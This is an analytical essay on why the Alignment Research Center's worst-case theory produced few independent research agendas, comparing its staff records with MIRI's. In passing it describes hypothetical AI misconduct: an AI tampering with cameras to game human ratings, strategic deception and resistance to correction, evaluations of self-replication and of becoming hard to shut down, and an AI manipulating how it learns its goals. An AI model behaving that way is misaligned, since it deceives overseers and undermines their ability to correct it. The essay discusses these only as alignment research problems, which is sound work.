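# Why worst-case alignment theory at the Alignment Research Center produced few independent research agendas

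## The Alignment Research Center and what counts as a descendant agenda

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, which concerns how to build AI systems that do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. ARC has looked for methods that would work however the empirical facts about neural networks turn out, whereas most alignment researchers look for training or monitoring methods that work on existing models. In ARC's approach, called worst-case theory, one plausible account of how a proposal could fail is enough to reject it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit in late 2025, recalls that ARC had a reputation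 for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

Research groups influence their field partly through the people they train. Few people from ARC's theory team seem to have started their own theoretical programmes, while former researchers of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appear to have done so more often. MIRI is an older nonprofit known for mathematical work on idealised agents, which are reasoners simple enough to define exactly and prove theorems about. Its researchers asked, for instance, how such an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about.

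To check the impression that ARC's worst-case theory produced few independent research agendas, we need a dated history of ARC, whose leadership and plans have changed more than once. We also need a rule for deciding when someone has founded an agenda.

### ARC from 2021 to 2026

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, spent a few months planning, and announced ARC in April, when he was its only researcher. He wanted to build a small theory team and expected to eventually test its techniques and help AI companies adopt them. *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, dates ARC's first technical report and a call for applicants to 14 December 2021. The report posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when no human could check the answer.

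Alongside its theorists, ARC had a second team, ARC Evals, which tested what existing AI models could do. Beth Barnes, who had also worked on alignment at OpenAI, joined in 2022 to start the team and was hiring by September. In March 2023 the team reported on versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and concluded that neither appeared able to replicate on its own and become hard to shut down. In December 2023 ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

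Four months later, on 16 April 2024, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities of national security concern. He was later technical lead at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

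Jacob Hilton led ARC while Christiano was away. He trained as a pure mathematician and had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. The profile *Jacob Hilton*, on the website of the research training programme MATS, gives his title as researcher and executive director. The profile is undated, so it is unclear when he took over, but it was most likely when Christiano left for government. ARC's work continued in the meantime, and a post on its blog describes the theoretical progress of 2025 as the fastest its author had seen since first interning there in 2022.

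Christiano announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which LessWrong dates to 4 August 2026. He wrote that he had already returned but gave no starting day, so he resumed the job by 4 August. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In September the Alignment Research Center's staff page listed five full-time researchers, including both men, and showed Christiano as executive director, president and one of three board members. He also spends one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and on 9 September he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He was still head of ARC in November, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

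Christiano returned to lead ARC's effort to explain neural networks' behavior through their internal workings and use those mechanistic explanations to predict how a model will act in new conditions. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that case. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He also expects the group to grow quickly, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Any count of what former ARC researchers have founded therefore reflects only the situation in late 2026, and the group may soon be larger or may have learned that its current approach doesn't work.

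### The worst-case method

Christiano set out the method in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*. It addresses what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The researcher proposes a training algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. Suppose developers train one model to predict what cameras will show after a given action, ask people to rate the predicted footage, and have the AI choose plans whose footage looks good. If the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do, the AI could choose a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the footage looks excellent. For Christiano, that possibility was enough to reject the algorithm, even without knowing that the failure would happen. The researcher next looks for an algorithm that avoids the failure, then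 for a story in which the replacement fails. An algorithm also fails if it is safe but too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. The researcher tests the stories too, by filling in their details and discarding any that contradict themselves or known facts. The cycle can end with an algorithm precise enough to implement for which nobody can find a failure story, or with a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which Christiano would also count as a victory.

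This is a much higher standard than working well on present models. Christiano thought it might be impossible to meet, and guessed that he had a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy that did. He expected the standard to make research faster, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He also hoped it would lead to methods that worked even if AI developed in unforeseen ways. He never proposed replacing experiments with theory. In the same essay, he tentatively suggested a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected investment in applied work to exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude.

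### A test for descendant agendas

An agenda is more than an interest in a topic. It has a stated problem, a reason to think that solving the problem would help, and a sustained line of work on it. A descendant agenda is one whose founder trained in an earlier group, drew on that group's ideas, and directs the new work independently. To apply this to actual careers one needs conditions that an outsider could check from public records:

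- The founder did research inside the parent group for a substantial period, months at the least.
- The founder has published a problem statement that is more than a restatement of the parent's.
- The parent group does not decide what the founder works on.
- The work has lasted at least a year.

Because the comparison is between two schools of theory, the problem also has to be a theoretical one.

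These conditions have drawbacks. A programme that its founder keeps private will fail the test however good it is. A year is short for mathematical research, though long for AI, and anyone who left ARC after late 2025 cannot have met that condition yet. Intellectual debt is harder to establish than the other listed facts because people pick up ideas from colleagues without recording it. The workable rule is to presume that a founder's training created the debt unless the founder's problem clearly came from somewhere else.

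Three other outcomes are easy to confuse with a descendant agenda. The one most often mistaken for it is probably continuing the parent's work. Someone who leaves ARC for a university and keeps developing ARC's methods for explaining neural networks has spread ARC's agenda without founding another. Taking over inside the organisation doesn't found one either. ARC's technical agenda changed a good deal in the period before Christiano's return, but new problems that researchers pose within ARC remain ARC's problems, so Hilton's years in charge do not count as a descendant. This definition is harsh on an organisation that lets its staff redirect its research, because they have less reason to leave.

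Adoption is different because the people involved never trained in the group. ARC has run a public contest with the company AIcrowd for better ways to estimate the behaviour of small random neural networks. A contestant who does well has adopted ARC's problem. Many contestants would be good evidence of ARC's influence, but not of what its own trainees went on to do.

The last outcome is a spin-off, an organisation that starts inside the group and leaves to do something else.

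### METR as the test case

METR is the obvious candidate for a successful descendant of ARC, and it meets most of the conditions. It began as an ARC project and has been a separate organisation since December 2023, well over the required year. Christiano kept some influence for a time as a board member and technical advisor, but according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he is no longer affiliated with it. Its own public mission is to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well the countermeasures work.

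It is doubtful that METR's founder, Barnes, counts as a trainee of ARC's theory group. She came to ARC from OpenAI to start the evaluation team, rather than working in the theory group and then leaving to start her own project. According to NIST's biography of Christiano, he launched the initiative, which would make METR a second project of ARC's founder rather than one started by a trainee.

METR is a spin-off because it is independent and came out of ARC but is not a theoretical programme. It studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It measures how well agents carry out tasks on a computer and investigates incidents. More recently, it has examined whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. That last question is close to ARC's concerns, but METR studies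 it by assessing real systems, whereas a worst-case theorist would look for a method that works for any system.

### How the definition can decide the answer

Leaving METR out makes ARC look much less influential. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also says that many developers have adopted policies built on an approach it prototyped, in which a company's safeguards scale with the measured capabilities of its models. If every lasting organisation with roots in ARC counted as a descendant, a very small group would have produced an unusually influential one, and there would be little left to explain. That count would be a fair way to judge ARC's effect on AI safety, but it would not show whether people who learn worst-case theory go on to do new theory of their own.

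Loosening the other conditions has similar effects. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published three posts on obstacles in ARC's agenda between 30 April and 2 May 2025. He would qualify if independent published thinking about alignment were enough. Those posts do not qualify him under the stricter rule, because they criticise ARC's agenda rather than state and pursue another. Dropping the independence requirement would let in people who merely continued ARC's research elsewhere, and would probably raise MIRI's total too.

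The same rule has to apply to both institutes. If METR is excluded because it does no theory, MIRI should not be credited with an organisation that has moved just as far from mathematics. Even under the same rule, the raw totals are not comparable. MIRI had former staff for years before ARC existed, and ARC's first recruits arrived after Christiano started it alone in 2021, so people who trained at MIRI have had more time to leave, find a problem and work on it for a year. The number of people each institute trained matters as much, since two founders out of ten would be a better record than four out of fifty.

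### Five candidate explanations

If a difference remains after those adjustments, it has five plausible explanations, which overlap. For example, a group that publishes little also leaves newcomers more dependent on the people they can talk to in person.

- Judging which problems and failure stories deserved attention may have rested on Christiano's own intuitions, which colleagues could work alongside but could not take with them when they left.
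- ARC may have published too little, or too late, for anyone to build a separate programme on what it had learned.
- It may have hired very few people, and picked them for skill at solving hard mathematical problems more than for an inclination to pose new ones.
- Its central problem may have changed too often for a departing researcher to inherit a stable one.
- Experiments and evaluations may have drawn away people who would otherwise have founded theoretical programmes, much as government testing work drew away Christiano himself in April 2024.

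## Hiring and career records of ARC's theorists

Hiring is the easiest of the five explanations to check against public records. If ARC trained only a handful of theorists, and most of them are still there or left very recently, then few people have had the chance to start their own research agendas. The records support that conclusion, though their dates are incomplete. Of the researchers ARC has named, only one certainly left early enough to have spent a year on a new programme by now.

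### The research staff

ARC has always been small. Christiano started alone, and by December 2021 he had one colleague, Mark Xu. ARC's June 2023 advert for theorists named Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton as the three permanent members of the theory team. By mid-2025 there were four, according to ARC's job advert *Researcher (expression of interest)*. ARC's staff page listed six full-time researchers in May 2026 and five in September, when Eric Neyman and George Robinson were no longer listed and Christiano had returned. In both 2023 and 2025, ARC also reported having had between zero and three temporary researchers at a time.

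| Researcher | Before ARC | Known dates at ARC | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | April 2021 to April 2024; back by 4 August 2026 | Executive director of ARC |
| Mark Xu | Unknown | December 2021 or earlier to at least May 2025 | Not on the September 2026 list; next position unknown |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | June 2023 or earlier to the present | Vice-president of research at ARC |
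| David Matolcsi | Unknown | October 2023 to January 2025 | European AI Office |
| Eric Neyman | PhD in theoretical computer science, Columbia | Intern in 2022; joined the staff after his PhD; still at ARC in July 2026 by his own account | Not on the September 2026 list; next position unknown |
| Victor Lecomte | Unknown | Start unknown | Full-time researcher at ARC |
| George Robinson | PhD student in number theory, Oxford | Start unknown; left by September 2026 | Independent researcher in London |
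| Wilson Wu | Interpretability research | Start unknown | Full-time researcher at ARC |
| Mike Winer | Physics postdoc, Institute for Advanced Study | Affiliated by late 2025 | Full-time researcher at ARC |
| Zihao Chen, Jiawei Li, Michael Sklar, Jacob Stavrianos | Unknown | Contributed to a joint project; roles and dates unknown | Unknown |

The four people in the last row appear in a blog post in which the Alignment Research Center credited work to its researchers, visitors and collaborators without specifying each person's role. There were probably other interns and visitors whose names never appeared on the website, so the table is most complete for permanent staff.

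Some of these people already knew other schools of alignment research, so ARC wasn't hiring only people who had learned about alignment from Christiano. According to *Wilson Wu*, a profile on the website of the training programme MATS, Wu had worked on compact proofs and singular learning theory, two alternative approaches to interpretability. Compact proofs are short formal proofs that a network performs at least as well as some stated level. Singular learning theory uses the geometry of a model's parameter space to study what the model learns. In June 2021, Xu published an introductory guide to Garrabrant induction, a method developed at MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

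### What the leavers did next

David Matolcsi is the clearest case of a theorist who left ARC without starting his own research agenda. He spent about fifteen months there, left in January 2025 and joined the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI policy and enforcement. He has had more than a year and a half to start a theoretical programme, but his three posts about ARC's agenda, which came out after he left, don't propose one of his own.

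George Robinson comes closer to having an independent agenda. His profile on the MATS website, *George Robinson*, describes him as an independent researcher formerly at ARC who wants to lead a research effort in London, so he directs his own work or soon will. But the London effort is meant to support what the profile calls a systematic and theoretically grounded approach to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. MATS describes ARC's agenda in almost the same words in Wu's profile and in *Eric Neyman*.

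The projects Robinson offers trainees point the same way. MATS lists three kinds:

- Estimating mathematical quantities by analysing their structure, where people would usually rely on random sampling.
- Developing heuristic explanations of mathematical statements, meaning reasoned accounts that fall short of proof.
- Studying the theory of such arguments, including versions of the no-coincidence principle, the idea that a surprising mathematical pattern always has some underlying reason.

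All three are ARC problems. Robinson is continuing ARC's agenda in another city, so he doesn't count as a founder under the definition. He also can't yet meet the one-year condition, since he was on ARC's staff list in May 2026. If his group develops its own problem, it could qualify in mid-2027 at the earliest. Among the named people who left ARC, he is still the most likely to produce a descendant agenda.

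Eric Neyman may not have left ARC. The only evidence that he left is that he is missing from the September page, which lists full-time researchers and so would also omit someone who had gone part-time. In late July 2026 he still described himself on his website as a researcher at ARC, working towards an algorithm that learns explanations of surprising behaviour in neural networks. If he did leave, it was too recently to meet the one-year condition.

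Neyman's earlier career shows how ARC's ideas can spread without anyone founding an agenda. He interned at ARC in 2022 as a PhD student at Columbia. That November, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, posed the problem of building a general procedure for making reasonable mathematical estimates without proof. Neyman took up the subject in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which treats the 2022 paper as the work closest to its own on deductive estimation. It seeks one framework for making estimates from a very large class of arguments. The thesis helped spread the idea, but the idea was still ARC's, and Neyman then went to work at ARC.

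Xu is the hardest to classify. He was ARC's second researcher and stayed for at least three years and five months, longer than anyone else whose dates are known except perhaps Hilton. His LessWrong profile placed him at ARC in May 2025, but he is not on the September 2026 list. If he left soon after May 2025, he has had time to meet the one-year condition. A theoretical programme of his own is the most likely way for ARC's count to rise from zero to one. There is no sign of one, but this is weak evidence that none exists because his next position is unknown. A private programme would not pass the test anyway.

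Too little is known about most of the visitors to classify them. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week stay, which is too short to count as training. The visitor worked on small projects that ARC chose to suit a background in statistical physics, and enjoyed them enough to want to keep thinking about the problems after leaving. This suggests that ARC can attract physicists, but someone who goes home and works on ARC's problems is an adopter.

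### How people came to work at ARC

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened its first hiring round in December 2021, alongside its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, it said it wanted one or two more researchers in early 2022 and hoped to grow significantly over the following years. Applicants needed no research background. ARC mainly looked for people who were excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples found in the ELK report. Candidates had a two-hour remote interview and then a day on site, and ARC preferred to give them a longer trial where it could. It expected early hires to help define its research.

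The same post explained how ARC differed from MIRI, which probably influenced who applied. ARC thought most MIRI researchers considered ARC's goal unachievable without some kind of philosophical breakthrough, whereas its own staff were perhaps fifty-fifty on this. Someone who shared MIRI's view had little reason to apply. ARC wanted people who thought it was worth searching now for algorithms that work in every plausible situation.

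As well as permanent jobs, the Alignment Research Center offered internships of one to three months, mainly for the summer of 2022. They paid $15,000 a month and were open to undergraduates, graduate students and anyone considering a career change. Neyman is the only intern from that year known to have later joined the staff.

The ELK prize, a contest ARC ran in early 2022 for proposed solutions to the ELK problem, was another way for outsiders to show what they could do. Entrants were doing much the same work that the hiring post described. According to Xu's profile, the first-round winners were announced on 26 January and the full results on 9 March. ARC's staff were therefore judging outsiders' ideas while looking for one or two new colleagues. None of the public profiles of ARC's later researchers mentions the contest, and no hire is known to have come from it. By June 2023 the permanent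 theory team had grown by one person, Hilton, whose doctorate is in set theory.

In the June 2023 post, ARC explained that its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It needed people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science more than it had in the previous round, whether or not they had worked on alignment. It planned to use visiting positions of one to three months to find out who would fit, and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. Only people with an established research record could expect to skip this stage.

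Researchers mostly worked alone on problems that ARC had broken into smaller pieces, and typically saw an adviser about twice a week. By 2025, ARC's advert no longer mentioned an adviser and instead emphasised collaboration, which took up about a quarter of a typical researcher's time. Christiano, who did most of the advising, had left for government in between, so the change may reflect his departure. It may also reflect a larger team with more shared problems.

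ARC then paused hiring twice. By January 2024 it had closed the round it opened in June 2023, and it did not expect to reopen until the second half of the year. It paused again in April 2025 and planned to resume around August. If it kept to both schedules, it was closed to new researchers for about ten of the nineteen months between January 2024 and August 2025. ARC gave no reason for either pause in its notices. One plausible reason is a shortage of supervisors, since a team of three or four can't supervise many visitors while doing its own research.

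The selection process also became more formal. The mid-2025 advert described a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles for theory applicants, followed by a half-hour non-technical call and a day on site. ARC was developing a separate process for people with some experience in machine learning experiments. It now expected to keep between a third and a half of its visitors. By the end of 2025, the usual visit lasted ten weeks.

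People also arrived through personal contacts. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a visit arranged through Winer, whom the visitor had met at a workshop on AI and physics when Winer was still a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Winer later gave a talk at Yale on his work with ARC and, over dinner there, invited the visitor to Berkeley. A small group can find good people this way, but they will tend to come from the academic fields its members already know.

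The newest route is MATS, which pairs trainees with established researchers. ARC took part in the theory track of its autumn 2026 programme. One applicant, a postdoc in integrable systems (a branch of mathematical physics), reached the second round and was rejected. In *ARC's research agenda*, the applicant asks whether ARC's mathematics is tractable and whether success would matter for safety, and plans to ask the same about other theory-first organisations. MATS could greatly increase the number of people who learn ARC's methods, but its 2026 trainees won't appear in a count of founders for some time.

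### How much research training this adds up to

Many start dates are missing, so the simplest way to estimate how much training ARC has provided is to use its headcounts. Excluding Christiano, who was not a trainee, ARC had no permanent researchers in April 2021, one in December 2021, two in June 2023, four in mid-2025, probably six in May 2026 and four in September 2026. The table assumes that the number changed steadily between those dates.

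| Period | Months | Average researchers | Researcher-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2021 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| December 2021 to June 2023 | 18 | 1.5 | 27 |
| June 2023 to June 2025 | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | 11 | 5 | 55 |
| May to September 2026 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | | 178 |

The total of 178 researcher-months is about 14.8 researcher-years, but this estimate depends on a few guesses. If ARC still counted Christiano as staff in mid-2025 and May 2026, while he was working for the government, the total falls to 153 months, or about 12.8 years. Matolcsi arrived and left between two of the headcounts, so the method may not count his time at all. Including it would raise the total to about 16 years.

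Temporary researchers probably add only a few researcher-years. Six people joined the permanent staff after June 2023: Matolcsi, Neyman, Lecomte, Robinson, Wu and Winer. If all six started as interns or visitors, and ARC kept between a third and a half of its interns and visitors, then twelve to eighteen people came for short stays. At ten weeks each, they would have spent 120 to 180 weeks at ARC, or 2.3 to 3.5 years. Adding the permanent staff brings the total to about 17 or 18 researcher-years. The total could be much higher if ARC usually had three temporary researchers at once, as it did at its busiest.

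A single university research group with four doctoral students would provide the same amount of training in less than five years. Much of ARC's training is also recent, with 75 of the 178 researcher-months in the table (42 percent) coming after June 2025. Anyone who did some of that later work would have had to leave ARC within the first few months after June 2025 to have spent a year on their own agenda by September 2026.

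### Small intake as an explanation

The hiring explanation combines two claims. The first is that ARC trained too few people to expect many founders, and the second is that it picked people who were unlikely to become founders. These claims need different evidence, and the evidence for the first is much better.

At most four of the named permanent researchers have left: Matolcsi, Robinson, Neyman and Xu. Only Matolcsi certainly left early enough to have met the one-year condition, though Xu may have too. Suppose one in five theorists who leave a research group goes on to found an agenda, which would be an impressive rate for any group. There would then be a 64 percent chance that neither of two leavers founded one (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Even if all four had left early enough, the chance that none did would be 41 percent. The lack of founders among so few people is therefore weak evidence that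 anything at ARC discouraged them.

This argument is weaker if short-term visitors count. On the estimate above, between six and twelve of them did not join the staff, and at least some of those left years ago. If there were ten eligible leavers, each with the same one-in-five chance of founding an agenda, the chance that none did would be only 11 percent. But someone who spent ten weeks on a problem that ARC chose is much less likely to build a programme on ARC's ideas than someone who spent three years there. Nobody has published a list of these visitors and their later work, so we don't know whether any of them founded an agenda.

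ARC hoped in 2021 to grow significantly, but by June 2023 it had three permanent theorists. It had money for salaries, offering $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and was willing to read many applications and consider people without research experience. The limits seem to have been internal: a high bar for permanent jobs, long pauses in hiring, and perhaps a shortage of people to supervise. If newcomers needed a lot of Christiano's time, ARC's dependence on him would explain part of the small intake. The hiring records don't show how much each cause contributed.

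### Selection as an explanation

Some evidence suggests that ARC chose people for their ability to solve problems it had already posed. In both its 2023 and 2025 job adverts, ARC said it was looking for people "who could contribute to our research agenda". The 2025 hiring process began with a test of mathematical puzzles, which measures how well someone solves a stated problem but not whether they can find a good one.

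ARC has extended the same division of labour to outsiders. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), Winer explains that ARC's estimation problems are easy to hand out to academics in different fields. One academic might extend a method from simple networks to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, while another works on Turing machines or a condensed matter physics problem. This brings in people from many more fields than the permanent staff covers, but each works on a problem that ARC has already chosen.

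Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is deciding what its methods should align an AI to. He believes few people have both the strong understanding of ARC's methods and the decent knowledge of alignment research that this work requires, and he hopes to learn enough to tackle it himself. Founding a new alignment agenda probably takes a similar combination, so a team recruited mainly from mathematics and physics may take longer to produce founders. Winer is describing people in general, though, and doesn't blame ARC's hiring for the shortage.

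Other parts of the record count against the selection claim, because they show that ARC didn't screen out everyone inclined to set their own research direction. In 2021 ARC asked for people who wanted to invent algorithms and find ways to break them, and it expected early hires to help define its research. Its two later adverts put more weight on technical background, but ARC still wanted newcomers to help shape its research, and both adverts mentioned a weekly meeting where staff often discussed what to work on. Wu had already worked within two other agendas when he joined. Robinson, a specialist in algebraic number theory, is the kind of person ARC sought in the later adverts, and he now wants to lead a group. He prefers trainees who can do productive research without a formal problem statement.

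The timing is a bigger problem for the hiring explanation. ARC's stronger preference for mathematicians and physicists began with the 2023 round. Everyone who joined the permanent staff after that, except Matolcsi, stayed at ARC until at least 2026, so their backgrounds can't explain why there were no descendant agendas before then. The relevant people for the earlier period are Xu, Hilton and the 2022 interns. ARC recruited Hilton after a research career elsewhere, and the others when it was asking for inventiveness. The preference for mathematicians and physicists might reduce the number of founders in future, but it has had little opportunity to do so yet.

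A proper test would compare the people ARC hired with similar applicants it turned down, to see which group went on to pose more new problems. Nobody has published that comparison. The rejected MATS applicant belongs to the second group and is now publicly assessing several theoretical agendas, which at least shows an interest in choosing among problems. But one applicant from 2026 is far too little evidence to support a conclusion, and assessing agendas is different from founding one.

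## How many agendas MIRI's researchers founded, and whether the difference is real

Under the definition used for ARC, one MIRI researcher has clearly founded a descendant agenda and as many as five others may have. ARC's count is zero. MIRI is probably ahead, but it also did several times as much research, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

MIRI is twenty-one years older than ARC, but it dates its focus on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents, only to 2013 (MIRI, 2024). In 2017 it moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, most of which it kept private. A smaller group continued the mathematics until the end of June 2024, when MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, whose members planned to continue as independent researchers. ARC's theorists are therefore best compared with the people who did theory at MIRI between 2013 and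 2024.

### The candidates

Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest example of a MIRI researcher who founded an agenda. She was a research associate, a part-time role for people with jobs elsewhere, and MIRI's *Our Team* lists her other job as algorithm engineer at a technology company. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she treats an AI as something that learns from its environment and studies what one can prove about how it will behave.

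A central part of the agenda is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads probability over a set of hypotheses about the world, and the usual guarantees hold only if one of those hypotheses is true. But the real world contains the reasoner and is more complicated than any hypothesis the reasoner could work with, so the guarantees fail. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case they permit. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists decision theory, embedded agency (reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about) and reflection among the framework's applications. These were all MIRI topics, so the framework clearly draws on MIRI's work.

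Kosoy's agenda also exists outside MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its sister project ALTER-US supports learning-theoretic safety research and had hired Appel and one other person while MIRI was turning away from mathematics. Rice, in *AI Watch*, a directory of people in AI safety last updated in June 2024, credits the agenda to Kosoy without naming an organisation, but credits embedded agency to MIRI. It is doubtful whether Kosoy meets the training condition, since an associate with another job spends less time with a group than its staff do.

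Abram Demski was on MIRI's research staff and has kept working on theory since he left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he calls his main programme Tiling Agents, the study of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. Suppose an agent never deceives its operators and can replace itself with a faster version. It should do so only if it can trust the new version to be just as honest, but there are well-known logical limits on proving that a reasoner as strong as itself is reliable. Demski thinks self-trust is the bottleneck and looks for conditions that would justify it. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile for prospective trainees, also includes the question of when humans can justifiably trust AI systems.

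Demski has worked independently for more than a year. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he ran a project with four mentees in spring 2025, two of whom became coauthors of his paper on it, and the group kept meeting weekly afterwards. But the research problem he works on is largely MIRI's. MIRI describes Benya Fallenstein, who joined in 2014, as working on how agents reason about future versions of themselves, and Demski expected mainly to continue doing agent foundations research. George Robinson's London group does not count for ARC because it continues ARC's work, and Demski's project does not count for MIRI for the same reason.

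Scott Garrabrant is a similar case. He was the main author of logical induction in 2016 and introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. In the usual model of an agent, the agent and its environment are given, and fixed inputs and outputs connect them. In Cartesian frames, the boundary between the two depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Either framework could have been the basis of a descendant agenda if he had developed it elsewhere, but he developed both at MIRI. He left with the rest of the team in June 2024. In a comment on MIRI's announcement, a reader who was helping the team find a sponsor said the team had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda.

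Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019 to work on inner alignment for amplification. Inner alignment means getting a trained model to pursue the goal it was trained for, rather than another goal that happened to score well in training. Amplification is Christiano's proposal for supervising a capable AI by giving a human overseer the help of many AI assistants. Hubinger's plan therefore owed at least as much to Christiano as to MIRI, and it doesn't count as an independent agenda anyway because he pursued it on MIRI's staff. It is unresolved whether he later founded a theoretical agenda indebted to MIRI.

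Job histories do not settle four other cases, of which Andrew Critch's is the strongest. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced his paper on open-source game theory, the study of agents that can read one another's source code. The paper gives a criterion for when such agents will cooperate. Rice also lists him at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and at Encultured AI, a company he co-founded in 2021. He would qualify if, at either place, he has posed a new theoretical problem that grew out of his work at MIRI.

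Critch, Jessica Taylor and two colleagues also wrote an agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, but it was MIRI's own. Rice lists no organisation besides MIRI for Taylor or Alex Altair, but either may have gone on to work independently and so had no organisation to list. Rice also lists Ryan Carey at four institutions besides MIRI, so even if he has founded an agenda, its ideas may not have come from MIRI.

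Buck Shlegeris, the contact for MIRI's workshops in 2019, later went to Redwood Research. Redwood does mainly experimental safety work, so he does not belong in a count of theorists, for the same reason METR does not.

| Researcher | Known role at MIRI | Descendant agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate by 2019 | Yes, if associates count as trainees |
| Abram Demski | Research staff by 2019; left in 2024 | Only if continuing MIRI's theory counts |
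| Scott Garrabrant | Lead author by 2016; left in June 2024 | Only if continuing MIRI's theory counts |
| Evan Hubinger | Hired in 2019; still there in December 2020 | Unresolved |
| Andrew Critch | Researcher, dates unknown | Unresolved |
| Jessica Taylor | Researcher, dates unknown | Unresolved |
| Ryan Carey | Role and dates unknown | Unresolved |
| Alex Altair | Role and dates unknown | Unresolved |
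| Buck Shlegeris | Staff by 2019 | No |

If Kosoy counts, other associates need checking too. Stuart Armstrong has also done a good deal of original theory, including work on how an AI can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. But Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute employed him while he was an associate, and Rice attributes his value-learning agenda to that institute, so crediting the institute is at least as reasonable as crediting MIRI.

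### How the definition changes the count

The narrowest reasonable rule counts only former staff who posed a new problem. No one from MIRI clearly meets it, which puts MIRI level with ARC. Kosoy qualifies if associates count. Demski qualifies under a looser rule that also counts people who independently continue a group's theory, and so does Garrabrant if he has done what MIRI announced.

| Rule | Clear cases at MIRI | MIRI's total if every open case qualifies |
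|---|---|---|
| Former staff with a new problem | 0 | 5 |
| The same, plus associates | 1 | 6 |
| The same, plus independent continuation | 2 | 8 |

The looser rule would also raise ARC's count above zero, since it would include Robinson once his independent work had lasted a year.

Loosening the rule further, so that ARC itself counted as a MIRI descendant, would go too far, because Christiano's central problems grew out of his own work on supervising AI, much of it at OpenAI. Rice does list Christiano among the people who have been at MIRI, but without giving a role or dates. Still, the two schools had some contact. Mark Xu, later at ARC, started in AI safety with Hubinger as his mentor while Hubinger was at MIRI. If Xu does turn out to have founded an agenda, both groups could claim some credit.

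### How much training MIRI provided

Rice names 185 people who have been at MIRI and 25 who have been at ARC. These totals are a poor guide to how many researchers either group trained, and researcher-years are a better measure. The MIRI list includes donors and advisers, such as Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, as well as office staff, and the ARC list includes people from the evaluation team.

MIRI (2019) said it had added eight research staff since the end of 2017 and that a ninth would bring the total to 20 in February 2020, which implies about eleven at the end of 2017. Growth had begun earlier in 2017, when MIRI hired two research fellows from Google (MIRI, 2017). The estimate below leaves out MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the estimate for ARC left out Christiano. It assumes one other researcher at the start of 2013, steady growth to ten by the end of 2017, and a steady fall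 after 2020 to the five theorists named on the team page.

Many of the people MIRI hired after 2017 were engineers, since much of its work at the time was in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. The table therefore has a separate estimate for theorists, which assumes there were five of them throughout the later years.

| Period | Years | Researchers, average | Researcher-years | Theorists, average | Theorist-years |
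|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | 5 | 5.5 | 27.5 | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| 2018 to 2019 | 2 | 14 | 28 | 5 | 10 |
| 2020 | 1 | 19 | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| January 2021 to June 2024 | 3.5 | 12 | 42 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 11.5 | | 116.5 | | 60 |

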